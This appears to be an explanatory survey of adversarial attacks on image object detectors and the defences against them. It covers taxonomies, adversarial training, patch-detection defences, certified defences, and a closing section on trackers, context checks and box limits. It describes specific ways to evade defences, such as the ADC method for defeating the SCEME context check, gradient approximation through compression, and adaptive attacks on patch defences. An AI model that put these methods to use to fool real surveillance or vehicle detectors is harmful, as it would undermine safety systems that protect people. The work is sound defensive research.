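The forms of perturbation overlap because they combine three separate properties: whether the change is digital or physical, how much of the image it covers, and whether the attacker can reuse it. A patch on a lens is physical and works as a universal perturbation. Like a patch, the rectangle attack changes only small areas, but it is digital and specific to one image.

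Access levels also overlap, since someone with the weights can query their own copy of the model. For noRecognition, TechSpot reports Swearingen's claim that each failed test gives his pattern generator more data. This suggests a search guided by results, so he may be using white-box access in much the same way as query access. The table records the access he has, because the reports don't say whether he also uses gradients.

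### Attacks with no clear place

Ten of the 23 attacks in the survey do not fit naturally into any of the three effect categories. Mislabelling would fit if a wrong label counted as a missed object, as it does for Kotuliak and colleagues, but that category would then mix wrong labels with empty outputs. Shifted boxes have the same problem.

Attacks that use light are also hard to classify. Winter's group includes projected patterns among physical patches, which is reasonable when the light falls on an object. But a projector can change its pattern from frame to frame and leaves nothing on the object for an investigator to find. A laser pointed at the camera acts on the sensor and may not produce a recognisable patch in the scene.

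Other attacks fit a category that leaves out their main advantage. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present a black T-shirt with heating elements and dyes that change colour when warm, so the adversarial pattern appears only when the wearer switches on the heat. "Physical patch" is correct, but the grid has no place to record that a guard who inspects the shirt while it is cold would see nothing unusual.

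An attacker might not need a perturbation. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (Shams, Nassi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid detection without adversarial accessories. For example, a person who kept to places where a detector works badly would add no noise, mask or pattern to the image. Whether this counts as an attack is debatable, but a company measuring how often its cameras miss people should include it.

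### When one answer settles another

The answer to one question sometimes limits the answer to another. Someone who buys a ready-made adversarial shirt usually can't inspect or query the cameras they will pass, so you can infer much about their access from the tool's origin. An ordinary printed pattern also has to work in many video frames, because the wearer can't change it for each one.

Other links may only reflect what researchers chose to study. All three physical attacks in the survey are white-box attacks that hide people or objects. If physical attacks were no more likely than other attacks to hide things, the chance of all three doing so would be 11/23 × 10/22 × 9/21, or about 9%. Three attacks are too few to show a real connection, and the creation stickers are a counterexample.

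### Would two people classify an attack alike?

Nguyen's group and Winter's group both sort attacks by outcome, and 21 attacks appear in both surveys, which allows a rough test of the outcome categories. The groups assign the same outcome to 18 of the 21. They differ on TOG, Phantom Sponges and ADC (an attack designed to escape checks for unlikely combinations of objects), all of which can have more than one effect.

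Nguyen and colleagues list latency as the only effect of Phantom Sponges, while Winter and colleagues list fabrication and latency. Winter's group puts TOG and ADC under "other", although it describes the same outcomes that Nguyen's group lists. Most of the disagreement would disappear if both groups named every effect of each attack. Independent groups might agree less, since Winter's group knew the earlier survey and could have followed it.

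People agree less about reuse. Nguyen's group classifies the patch by Thys and colleagues as image-specific, but Thys's group trained one patch on many photographs so that it would hide different people. "Universal" would also be too strong, because the patch has to be on the person's body. The patch fits well in a middle category, "contextual scope", which *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) proposed for a fixed perturbation that works in a particular kind of situation.

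The access labels cause the most confusion. An attacker who has a model's weights but not its training data has white-box access in the classification used here, but Vassilev and colleagues give this as an example of grey-box access. If the attacker has the training data but not the weights, Larsen (2022), in *A Survey on Attacks and Defenses Targeting Region Proposals in Object Detectors*, calls the access white-box, while here it is query-based or no-box, depending on whether the attacker can submit images. Comparing "white-box" results from two papers therefore requires first checking what each attacker had.

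### The smallest repairs

Most of these problems have simple solutions. The classification should allow an attack to have several effects, and the list of effects should include mislabelled and misplaced objects. Recording the aim separately from the measured result also helps, because an untargeted attack can then be classified by its results even though it has no specific aim.

The question about the perturbation's form should be split into three: where the change enters (the image file, the scene or the camera), how much of the image it covers, and how widely the attacker can reuse it. Winter's group already separates digital from physical perturbations, patches from whole-image changes, and image-specific from universal perturbations. Adding the camera as an entry point accounts for lens patches and lasers. Adding "one kind of situation" as a level of reuse between image-specific and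 universal accounts for most printed patterns.

A description of attacker access should always name the target. Tool origin belongs in a description of the attacker, because it doesn't affect how the perturbation works. It is less useful to a defender than knowing whether they can get a copy of the pattern. According to Fast Company Middle East, noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. A public pattern and a private one may both be newly developed, but a defender can test only the public one.

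The table classifies the six attacks again with these changes.

| Attack | Effects | Enters through | Area | Reuse | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG vanishing | missed | image file | whole image | one image | white-box |
| Creation stickers | false | scene | part | one kind of situation | white-box |
| Phantom Sponges | slow, false, some missed | image file | whole image | any image | white-box |
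| Translucent patch | missed | camera | part | any image | white-box, if the target is the design model |
| Rectangle attack | missed, misplaced | image file | part | one image | query-based |
| noRecognition car wrap | missed | scene | part | one kind of situation | no-box for the Flock camera |

This makes the classification more precise but much larger. Five effects can form 31 non-empty sets. Three entry points, two sizes of area and three degrees of reuse give 18 forms. With three access levels, there are now 31 × 18 × 3 = 1,674 combinations. At that size, the scheme works better as a template to fill in for each attack than as a grid for finding gaps. The original 27 combinations are still useful for a first overview.

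### Other schemes and their users

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it covers far more than evasion, including poisoning and the theft of private data. It is meant for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems.

NIST's divisions are too coarse for detectors. Phantom Sponges both delays the output and makes it wrong, so it belongs under availability and integrity, which NIST treats as separate goals. NIST could list it under both without adding a category, since it already lists some kinds of poisoning under more than one goal. NIST also describes universal and physical attacks under white-box evasion, although the stickers tested on commercial cars were no-box attacks.

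MITRE ATLAS describes what an attacker does, which suits a security team reconstructing an incident. *Craft Adversarial Data*, its entry on making adversarial inputs, lists white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation, black-box transfer and manual modification. Manual modification covers simple edits, such as blurring a logo, which are easy to overlook in a scheme based on model access. According to the entry, an attacker with the weights or query access can check the attack before using it. But the entry's examples of effects are misclassification, missed detections and energy use, not false objects, and it doesn't distinguish a universal mask from a perturbation made for one image.

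The two academic surveys are better for comparing attacks on detectors. Winter's six attributes are environment, locality, knowledge, specificity, intent and outcome. They are few enough to apply quickly and keep a patch's size separate from its reuse. The taxonomy by Nguyen's group has 11 attributes, including the type of detector and the component under attack. An engineer who learns that several attacks exploit NMS knows to examine that component, which the attacks' effects alone wouldn't show.

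Assion and colleagues had another purpose, which was to invent new attacks for testing and training models. They treat an attack as a set of replaceable parts. In a typical example, the attacker minimises

(1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + δ, desired output) + γ‖δ‖

The loss L sets the effect, the average over N images sets how widely the perturbation should work, and the last term, weighted by γ, keeps the perturbation small. Replacing one part gives a new attack. The group started from an attack that removes pedestrians from the output of a segmentation model. They changed the desired output to make the model enlarge the pedestrians instead. They also replaced the size limit to create an attack that moves pixels slightly rather than changing their brightness. They show each new attack on a single street image, so the examples demonstrate the method but not how well the attacks work.

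Their scheme divides model knowledge into five levels and also records the attacker's data, the kind of change people should fail to notice, and the optimisation method. Choosing one option from each of its nine lists gives 25,920 combinations, though some are impossible. That many combinations are useful for designing varied tests, but too many for describing one incident. The scheme has no category for slowdowns because it assumes the attacker wants wrong predictions.

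| Scheme | What it adds | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | stage of the model's life, poisoning and privacy attacks | managing risk across an AI system |
| MITRE | the attacker's steps, including manual edits and checks | describing incidents and planning security tests |
| Winter and colleagues | separate attributes for locality and reuse | comparing attacks in a benchmark |
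| Nguyen and colleagues | type of detector and component under attack | finding the weak part of a detector |
| Assion and colleagues | kinds of imperceptibility, data knowledge, optimisation method | designing new tests |

Larsen built his categories in the opposite direction. He collected 16 attacks that target a detector's box predictions and sorted them into four groups by their common features. Because the groups came from existing papers, every group has members, but the groups can't reveal an attack that nobody has tried. A grid drawn up in advance can, but it also produces awkward cases like the ones above.

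The four questions add little to these schemes, since ATLAS already includes even tool origin. A researcher comparing detector attacks would do better to start with Winter's attributes and allow several outcomes for each attack. The four questions are more useful to someone who has just heard of an attack and wants to know what it does, how it reaches the camera, and who could carry it out.

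## Which defences answer each kind of perturbation?

The main defence against noise and universal masks is adversarial training, or training the detector on attacked images. Most defences against patches try to find the patch and cover it before the detector runs. Both approaches work fairly well against familiar attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence can often design a new attack that gets past it. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, but the proofs cover only tiny perturbations or a few patches of limited size.

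### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image an attacker could make within the budget:

minimise over θ: 𝔼ₓ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training uses the allowed perturbation that most increases the detector's loss on each image. Nobody can compute this perturbation exactly, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). They attack each batch of images using the current weights, then update the weights by training on the attacked images. This is slow because every update needs several attack steps.

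A simpler version computes the attacked images once, then fine-tunes the detector on that fixed set, continuing training from its existing weights. Winter and colleagues did this with the attacks from their benchmark. CAA and EBAD make the detector mislabel objects, OSFD causes errors of every kind, and Phantom Sponges applies a universal mask. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP on VOC images after fine-tuning on different sets.

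| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA (ε = 30) | EBAD (ε = 50) | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8% | 6.0% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 63.7% |
| Clean images | 75.8% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1% | 35.4% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 73.0% |
| CAA (ε = 30) | 72.2% | 66.3% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 66.8% |
| EBAD (ε = 50) | 68.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
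| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 69.6% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

The mixture of OSFD and EBAD gave the best protection overall. Compared with OSFD alone, it raised mAP against EBAD by 11.3 points and lowered it against OSFD by only 0.2. Some of that gain is expected, since the mixture includes EBAD images. The CAA result is stronger evidence because the mixture contained no CAA images. Against CAA, the mixture scored 69.6%, compared with 65.1% for OSFD alone and 66.8% for EBAD alone. It even beat the detector fine-tuned on CAA.

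Mixing helped Faster R-CNN more. Its mAP against OSFD was 33.7% after training on EBAD alone and 65.8% after training on the same mixture.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the detector and the strength of the attack. Fine-tuning on the mixture lowered clean mAP by 2.8 points on YOLOv3 and 6.1 points on Faster R-CNN, compared with fine-tuning on clean images. Training YOLOv3 on EBAD lowered it by 0.4 points at ε = 10 and 7.1 points at ε = 50.

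Adding clean images to the training set recovers little of this loss. When only a quarter of the training images carried CAA perturbations, YOLOv3's clean mAP rose by 2 points, but its mAP against OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%. Winter and colleagues therefore recommend attacking every training image.

Fine-tuning on Phantom Sponges almost eliminated that mask's effect on mAP but gave weak protection against the other attacks. The detector may have learned to ignore one pattern, in which case an attacker could train a new mask on the fine-tuned model. The benchmark didn't measure the fine-tuned detector's speed, so it is unclear whether the mask still slows it down.

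These scores probably overstate the protection, because the test perturbations seem to come from the original detector instead of the defended one. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.9% on images attacked by CAA with ε = 10, slightly more than its 73.5% on clean images. An attack that used the defended model's own gradients would have been very unlikely to improve its accuracy.

### Starting from a robust backbone

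In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked the defended models directly, using 20 steps of PGD with full access to the models and a budget of 8/255.

One earlier defence, AARD, failed this test. Its designers had reported 41.5% average precision under attack, but Li and colleagues measured 0.7%, which was worse than the 1.3% for the same kind of detector with no defence. They used the designers' code and weights and changed only the step size, from the whole budget of 8 levels to a quarter of it. With a step of 8 levels, a pixel that starts at 100 can only land on 92, 100 or 108. AARD relies on a component that recognises attacked images, but it worked only for large changes and missed attacks made in several small steps.

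Li and colleagues then improved adversarial training by starting with a backbone that had already gone through it on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs. Developers usually take a backbone trained to classify ImageNet and then train the whole detector on a smaller set of images with boxes. Earlier defences used adversarial training only in this second stage. The table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN on VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

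| Training | Clean | Attack on class labels | Attack on box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

The robust backbone halved the loss in clean accuracy, from 21.9 to 10.7 points, and made the detector harder to attack. But it helps only if later training doesn't overwrite what it has learned. When the backbone's learning rate was ten times as high, with the same optimiser, the scores fell to 54.2% on clean images and 21.2% under the attack on labels, hardly better than when starting from an ordinary backbone.

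The rest of the detector mattered less than the backbone. On COCO with a budget of 4/255, the group compared Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. With a robust ResNet-50 backbone, the three detectors scored 25.5%, 25.2% and 27.7% under the attack on labels. A newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, raised all three scores to about 32%. A developer who wants a more robust detector should therefore improve the backbone before changing the parts that produce the boxes.

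Robust backbones are free to download, which makes this defence cheap but also helps attackers. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred more easily between detectors that shared a backbone, so an attacker who guesses which public backbone a company used can build a better surrogate.

An attacker who has the weights can still easily degrade even the best of these detectors. The 32.2% in the table is less than half the clean score and about half what Faster R-CNN scored against OSFD after training on the mixture, although the budgets were similar. The two groups trained their models differently, but much of the gap is probably because one group computed its attack on the defended detector itself and the other apparently did not. Average precision under attack is lowest for small objects. On COCO, the defended Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scored 5.6% for small objects and 22.2%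 for large ones, averaged over several IoU thresholds.

### Compressing or cleaning the image

A developer can also try to remove the noise before the image reaches the detector. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the perturbation. This needs no retraining and works with any detector, but Winter and colleagues say it is incomplete and has to be combined with other defences.

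Purification uses a trained model to rebuild the image. One design uses an autoencoder, trained with the help of a second network to represent clean and attacked images similarly, so that the reconstruction leaves out the perturbation. The reconstruction may also lose real detail, such as a distant pedestrian a few pixels wide. Stronger purifiers exist for image classifiers. They are based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and Winter and colleagues list them as a direction for future work on detectors.

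Attackers can adapt to such filters. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful gradient, but an attacker can compress the image normally when running the detector and ignore the compression when computing the gradient. This works because the compressed image looks almost the same as the original, so the approximate gradient still points in a useful direction. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) used this method to test compression and smoothing as defences against patches.

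### Finding a patch and covering it

Training against small pixel changes doesn't prepare a detector for patches, because the pixels inside a patch can take any value. Most patch defences therefore look for the patch, cover it with a plain colour or smooth it out, and then run the detector on the result.

Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a segmentation network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. Liu and colleagues first trained the network on 55,000 attacked images, then repeatedly attacked it and trained it on the patches it had missed. The detector needs no retraining.

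An attacker may still make the network miss part of a patch, so SAC completes the shape. It assumes the patch is a square of a known size, s by s pixels. It tries that square at every position and covers each one that satisfies

(pixels where the square and the marked area differ) / s² ≤ γ

Suppose the real patch is 100 by 100 pixels and γ is 0.2. If the network gets at most 2,000 pixels wrong, counting both missed patch pixels and wrongly marked background, the real patch is among the squares that pass, so SAC is guaranteed to cover all of it. The guarantee doesn't apply above 2,000 errors.

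The patch size isn't known in advance, so for COCO images SAC tries squares with sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels. To handle other shapes, it also covers whatever the network marked, but this carries no guarantee. In practice, SAC may also stop before it reaches the real square, because it starts with a low γ and raises it only until some square passes, and a wrong one may pass first.

In the group's tests on COCO, patches of 100 by 100 pixels lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 49.0% to 14.4%, and SAC raised it back to 45.0% without lowering mAP on clean images. On APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches, SAC cut the attack's success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. The APRICOT patches rarely worked even without a defence, so COCO is the harder test.

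Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness level i. An area split evenly between two levels has an entropy of 1 bit, and one spread evenly over all 256 levels has 8 bits. Optimised patches tend to contain varied detail, so their entropy is high. Jedi then uses an autoencoder to fill in the shape of the suspicious area. Leaves or a crowd could also have high entropy, so the cut-off has to balance missed patches against damage to ordinary parts of the scene.

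PAD (patch-agnostic defence) needs no training on patches. It looks for areas whose content doesn't belong in the scene and that differ from their immediate surroundings. A colourful square on a grey coat meets both criteria, but a poster on a wall might too.

Training can help against patches too. Some developers train detectors on images with universal patches. Others limit how much the detector relies on an object's surroundings, so that a patch elsewhere in the image has less influence. The second method can't help when the patch is on the object itself.

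### How the patch defences compare

Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, and pasted them into 94,000 images. For six of the defences, the table gives the average precision for detecting people under attacks meant to hide them. "Lowest" is the worst result for any combination of detector and attack.

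| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average | Lowest | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | generative model that picks out areas unlike clean images | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | mismatch with the surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | detector trained on patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | sharp changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
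| SAC | trained segmentation network | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |

NutNet is the best choice in this table, since PAD and NAPGuard have similar averages but weaker worst-case results and longer running times. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. Even SAC, the fastest, took 44 milliseconds on the group's hardware, so it can't keep up with a camera that records 30 frames per second unless the system skips frames.

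The defence that locates patches most accurately does not always restore the most detections. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches best and NutNet's were only average, yet attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Covering part of a patch may be enough to stop it working, while covering too much can do harm because the mask may also hide the person. The defences found large patches more reliably than small ones, but the detectors still did worse on the images with large patches.

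Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at distances of 3 to 9 metres. As the distance increased, the attacks weakened and average precision rose from about 60% to 85%. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on. PAD, one of the best defences in the digital test, fell behind many of the others because it often mistook people for patches and covered them. A developer should therefore test a patch defence on photographs of people without patches as well as on attacked images.

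### Patches that look ordinary

Many patch defences assume that a patch looks like noise, or at least unlike an ordinary picture. Natural-looking patches break this assumption. The table compares the patch by Thys and colleagues with GNAP and DM-NAP, two kinds of natural-looking patch made with image generators. Each cell gives the average precision for detecting people, followed by the overlap (IoU) between the defence's mask and the real patch.

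| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9% | 52.4%, overlap 20.9% | 74.4%, overlap 65.2% | 68.4%, overlap 21.4% |
| GNAP | 73.5% | 73.5%, overlap 0.1% | 81.3%, overlap 10.6% | 83.2%, overlap 25.5% |
| DM-NAP | 71.2% | 71.4%, overlap 1.3% | 74.0%, overlap 35.0% | 84.6%, overlap 18.6% |

SAC almost never found the natural-looking patches, and NAPGuard found them much less often than the noisy patch. PAD located them about as well as the noisy patch, which makes sense because a picture of a dog on someone's chest still doesn't match the coat around it.

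The defences produced only small gains in average precision partly because these patches did little damage, though Zheng and colleagues describe the small gains as defence failures. Without any defence, the detectors kept more than 70% average precision, and with every defence in the table, they scored higher against GNAP than against the noisy patch. An attacker who chooses a natural-looking patch escapes the defence, but the attack is much weaker.

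One study found little difference in fine detail, or high-frequency content, between noisy and natural-looking patches, although a lack of detail is a common explanation for why defences miss the natural-looking ones. When the study compared the patches using an image classifier's features, the noisy patches resembled one another, while the natural-looking ones were further away. A defence trained on noisy patches has therefore learned what those patches look like, which doesn't help it recognise a natural-looking patch such as a cartoon dog.

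If this is right, more varied training patches should help, and they did. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, NAPGuard and Adyolo, another trained patch detector, on their new data. Average precision rose by a mean of 15.09 points over seven attacks, two of which were not in the training data. Against one of those two, AdvCloak, SAC's score rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. Without that result, the mean gain is 12.5 points. The retrained defences had been trained on every kind of natural-looking patch in this test, so the test doesn't show how well they would handle a new kind.

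### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack targets the detector and the defence together. Against LGS, for example, the attacker adds a smoothness term, like the total variation term described earlier, to the loss so that the perturbation has no sharp changes for LGS to remove.

Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks easily bypass SAC, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported that it was strongly robust to them. Each group designed its own adaptive attacks, so Zheng's may have been stronger. AARD's failure also showed that a defence can withstand its designers' attacks but fail against others.

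Adaptive attacks had the least effect on PAD, Jedi, the diffusion-based DIFFender, and Zmask, which looks for unusually strong activity inside the network. These defences resist the attacks for different reasons, some better than others.

PAD uses a large segmentation model, which makes gradient-based optimisation hard. DIFFender includes random steps, so the gradient changes on each run. Both defences make an effective patch harder to find, but don't show that none exists. An attacker could average the gradient over many random runs, as EOT does over lighting and angles, or search without gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner raised this concern in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

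Jedi and Zmask detect properties that seem to make patches effective. An attacker who lowers a patch's entropy to escape Jedi therefore also weakens the patch. But Jedi's average precision was only 58.9% against ordinary attacks, so an attacker may not need to adapt to it. Final scores under adaptive attack are a better basis for choosing a defence than the drop in score, because a defence with a low initial score can't drop as far.

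### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence has a proof that covers any attack within stated limits, including attacks not yet invented. The proof applies to individual objects or boxes, and the certified rate is the share of them for which it holds. That rate usually differs from the detector's accuracy when tested against a single attack.

Median smoothing protects against perturbations with a small L2 norm and works with existing detectors. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median of each box coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then for any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε, the median on the attacked image must lie between these two percentiles of the values on the clean image:

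Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, the percentiles are the 16th and 84th. If the left edge of a car's box is at pixel 196 at the 16th percentile and pixel 205 at the 84th, no perturbation within the budget can move the median edge outside that range. The system estimates the percentiles from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. If the detector misses the car in many of those copies, the range may be too wide to be useful.

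Li and colleagues note that certified detection works only for very small perturbations. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 0.25 spread evenly over a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels changes each value by about a seventeenth of one brightness level. The common budget, which allows changing every value by 8 levels, has an L2 norm of 34.8. To cover it with the same percentiles, median smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of about 35 times the full brightness range, which would hide the image content. Even a small patch can have about as large a norm, so median smoothing doesn't help against patches either. It is also slow, taking 10 seconds per image with 1,000 copies at 10 milliseconds each.

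DetectorGuard is designed for patches that hide objects. It scans every part of the image with a robust image classifier and raises an alert if the classifier finds an object where the detector reports no box. It guarantees that a patch within the assumed limits can't hide a certified object without triggering an alert. It doesn't find the patch or restore the missing box, so someone still has to decide how to respond.

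ObjectSeeker tries to restore the box. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, makes two copies of the image, each with a different side covered. If a patch lies entirely to the left of a vertical line, the copy with the left side covered does not contain the patch. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on all the copies and combines the boxes. An object is certified if, wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one patch-free copy still shows enough of the object for the detector to find it.

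Masking works best when the patch is away from the object. Adversarial shirts are harder to defend against this way, because any masked copy of the image that hides the patch also hides part of the pedestrian. The detector then has to recognise the person from what is left.

ObjectSeeker's certificate also requires limits on the size and number of patches. Zheng and colleagues used 30 lines in each direction. Covering each side of every line makes 120 copies, so at 10 milliseconds each, an image would take 1.2 seconds if the detector processed them one at a time. The computation grows exponentially with the number of patches, because the system must cover every combination of places they might be.

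The group tested both certified defences alongside ordinary ones against T-SEA, a patch attack that hides people from detectors. The table gives measured average precision, not certified rates.

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 29.8% | 43.7% | 41.0% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5% | 68.3% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
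| ObjectSeeker | 69.2% | 68.9% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| PAD | 86.6% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 81.3% |
| NutNet | 87.4% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 83.6% |

PAD and NutNet scored higher, but the attack wasn't designed to defeat them. The certified defences may still be the better choice against an attacker who can adapt, provided the patch stays within the limits they assume. The table doesn't show which is better in that case, because it doesn't include an adaptive attack or the share of people whose detection was certified.

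A certificate against missed objects doesn't protect against false detections, because adding boxes can never break it. A detector that reported a car at every possible position in every image would have a perfect certificate against missed cars, since no patch could make it miss one, but it would produce thousands of false positives.

The same problem affects the two patch defences. ObjectSeeker combines the boxes from its copies so that one clean view is enough to keep a real object in the output. But if a patch creates a phantom stop sign, the sign can appear in every copy where the patch is visible, and one of those copies may be enough to keep it in the output too. DetectorGuard raises an alert when there is evidence of an object but no box, so a phantom, which has a box but no object, doesn't trigger it. An attacker can also set off false alerts by placing something in the scene that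 the classifier, but not the detector, identifies as an object.

The certificate doesn't limit running time either. A patch can add so many phantom objects, in the thousands, that non-maximum suppression (NMS) and the tracker miss their deadlines, even though every real object is still detected and the certificate still holds. ObjectSeeker may make this worse because it collects candidates from many copies of the same image.

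## How do the effect, the access and the tools change the defence?

Stopping an attack that hides objects requires giving the system more chances to detect them. Stopping one that causes false detections requires more evidence before the system reports an object, and stopping a slowdown requires a limit on the work the system accepts. These aims conflict, so a defence against one effect can make another easier to cause. The attacker's access matters because some defences work only while the attacker can't see or query the model. The origin of the tools matters mainly because defenders can test their defences against public ones.

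### More chances to notice a hidden object

An attacker has to stay hidden from one video frame to the next, and a tracker can exploit this by carrying an object through frames in which the detector almost misses it. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteTrack does this. A box with a high score can start a new track, but one with a middling score can only continue an existing track, because a low score often means that something is partly blocking the view.

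Suppose the high band starts at 0.6 and the middle band at 0.25. If a pedestrian who already has a track turns round and shows a pattern that lowers their score from 0.9 to 0.3, the track continues, because a middle-band score can continue a track but not start one. Someone who shows the pattern from the moment they enter the picture never gets a track, so the middle band helps mostly against patterns that fail at some angles. It also lets other attackers use phantoms with modest scores to prolong false tracks and add to the tracker's work.

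A second sensor helps if the attack doesn't affect it. Ink on a shirt changes colours but not the distance that a lidar measures, so a car can still brake for something solid that its camera missed. A lidar can't read a stop sign, but stored images can show that one should be there. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a "time-traveling" defence that looks up old Street View photographs of the same place and takes a majority vote. It was fully effective in its own tests on traffic signs. It can't help with pedestrians, and it could miss a newly installed sign because the old photographs don't show it.

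The rule for combining sensors matters as much as the sensors. If a camera under attack misses 60% of people and a lidar misses 10%, and the errors are independent, a system that reports a person whenever either sensor does will miss only 6%. It will also report the false alarms of both, so false-alarm rates of 2% and 3% give a combined rate of almost 5%.

A person can immediately spot an intruder in a brightly patterned shirt, but the operator probably installed the detector because nobody has time to watch the video. If the detector misses the intruder in ten clips, and guards check a random 2% of the clips without detections, they have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, chance of seeing at least one of the ten. They would use their time better by checking the clips in which a motion sensor and the detector disagree.

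### Does the object fit the scene?

A phantom often appears where a real object of that kind would be unlikely. SCEME, a defence for Faster R-CNN, checks for this. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains how SCEME works and then shows how to evade it.

For each proposed region, SCEME computes a context profile, a list of numbers that describes how the region relates to the other objects, the background and the whole scene. Each class has its own autoencoder, trained to reconstruct the profiles of real objects of that class. If the detector labels a region "boat", SCEME passes its profile to the boat autoencoder. The reconstruction error should be small for a boat on water and large for a phantom boat on a road. SCEME flags the whole image if any region has a large error.

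This check is awkward to attack directly. SCEME chooses the autoencoder only after the detector has chosen a label, and the two networks may be disconnected, so the attacker can't simply follow one gradient from the reconstruction error back to the pixels. ADC splits the problem into three steps:

1. Change the image until the detector gives the chosen region the chosen label.
2. Leave the image alone and adjust the context profiles until the autoencoders reconstruct them well.
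3. Change the image again so that the detector produces both the chosen label and the adjusted profiles.

Yin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 brightness levels and gave the attacker full access to the detector and the check. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the detector, the share of those that also passed the check, and the product of the two.

| Aim and dataset | Attack | Fooled the detector | Passed the check | Both |
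|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object, VOC | ordinary | 90.5% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| False object, VOC | ADC | 68.2% | 96.4% | 65.7% |
| False object, COCO | ordinary | 78.1% | 19.4% | 15.1% |
| False object, COCO | ADC | 66.4% | 86.1% | 57.1% |
| Missed object, VOC | ordinary | 98.6% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| Missed object, VOC | ADC | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86.0% |

ADC defeats the SCEME check in most cases, but the check still stops about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise create a false object on VOC. Without SCEME, the ordinary attack would succeed in 90.5% of attempts. With SCEME, an attacker who knows everything about it succeeds in 65.7%. SCEME lowers the success rate much less when the attacker wants to hide something.

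SCEME may do better against stickers than these figures suggest. When Yin's group confined the perturbation to the region of the phantom, only 34.5% of attempts fooled the detector, because ADC could no longer adjust the rest of the scene. One whole-image attack turned a car into a television and part of the car park into a table, which made the television more plausible. An attacker with a small sticker couldn't alter the surroundings in this way. The attacks also tended to succeed less often when the image contained more objects.

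Yin and colleagues set the check's threshold so that it flagged one clean image in ten, which would mean about three false alarms per second on video at 30 frames per second. A threshold that flagged fewer clean images would let more attacks through. A rare but real scene, such as a boat that has fallen off a trailer, can also produce large errors, and a car still needs to react to the boat.

### Limiting work before it starts

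The obvious defence against a flood of phantoms is to limit the number of boxes, but the effect depends on where the limit is applied. The survey by Gu and colleagues calls a limit on what enters a computationally heavy stage an admission cap, and a limit on what leaves it an emission cap. Only an admission cap reliably reduces the computation inside that stage.

Ultralytics, the software behind several YOLO models, has a setting for the maximum number of detections. In the EVADE tests, lowering it from 300 to 10 cut the output under four latency attacks from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. But Ultralytics applies the limit only after non-maximum suppression (NMS) has found all the surviving boxes, so the result doesn't show that NMS did any less work. If NMS instead stopped after accepting 300 boxes, 20,000 candidates would require at most 300 × 20,000 = 6 million comparisons, rather than up to 200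 million.

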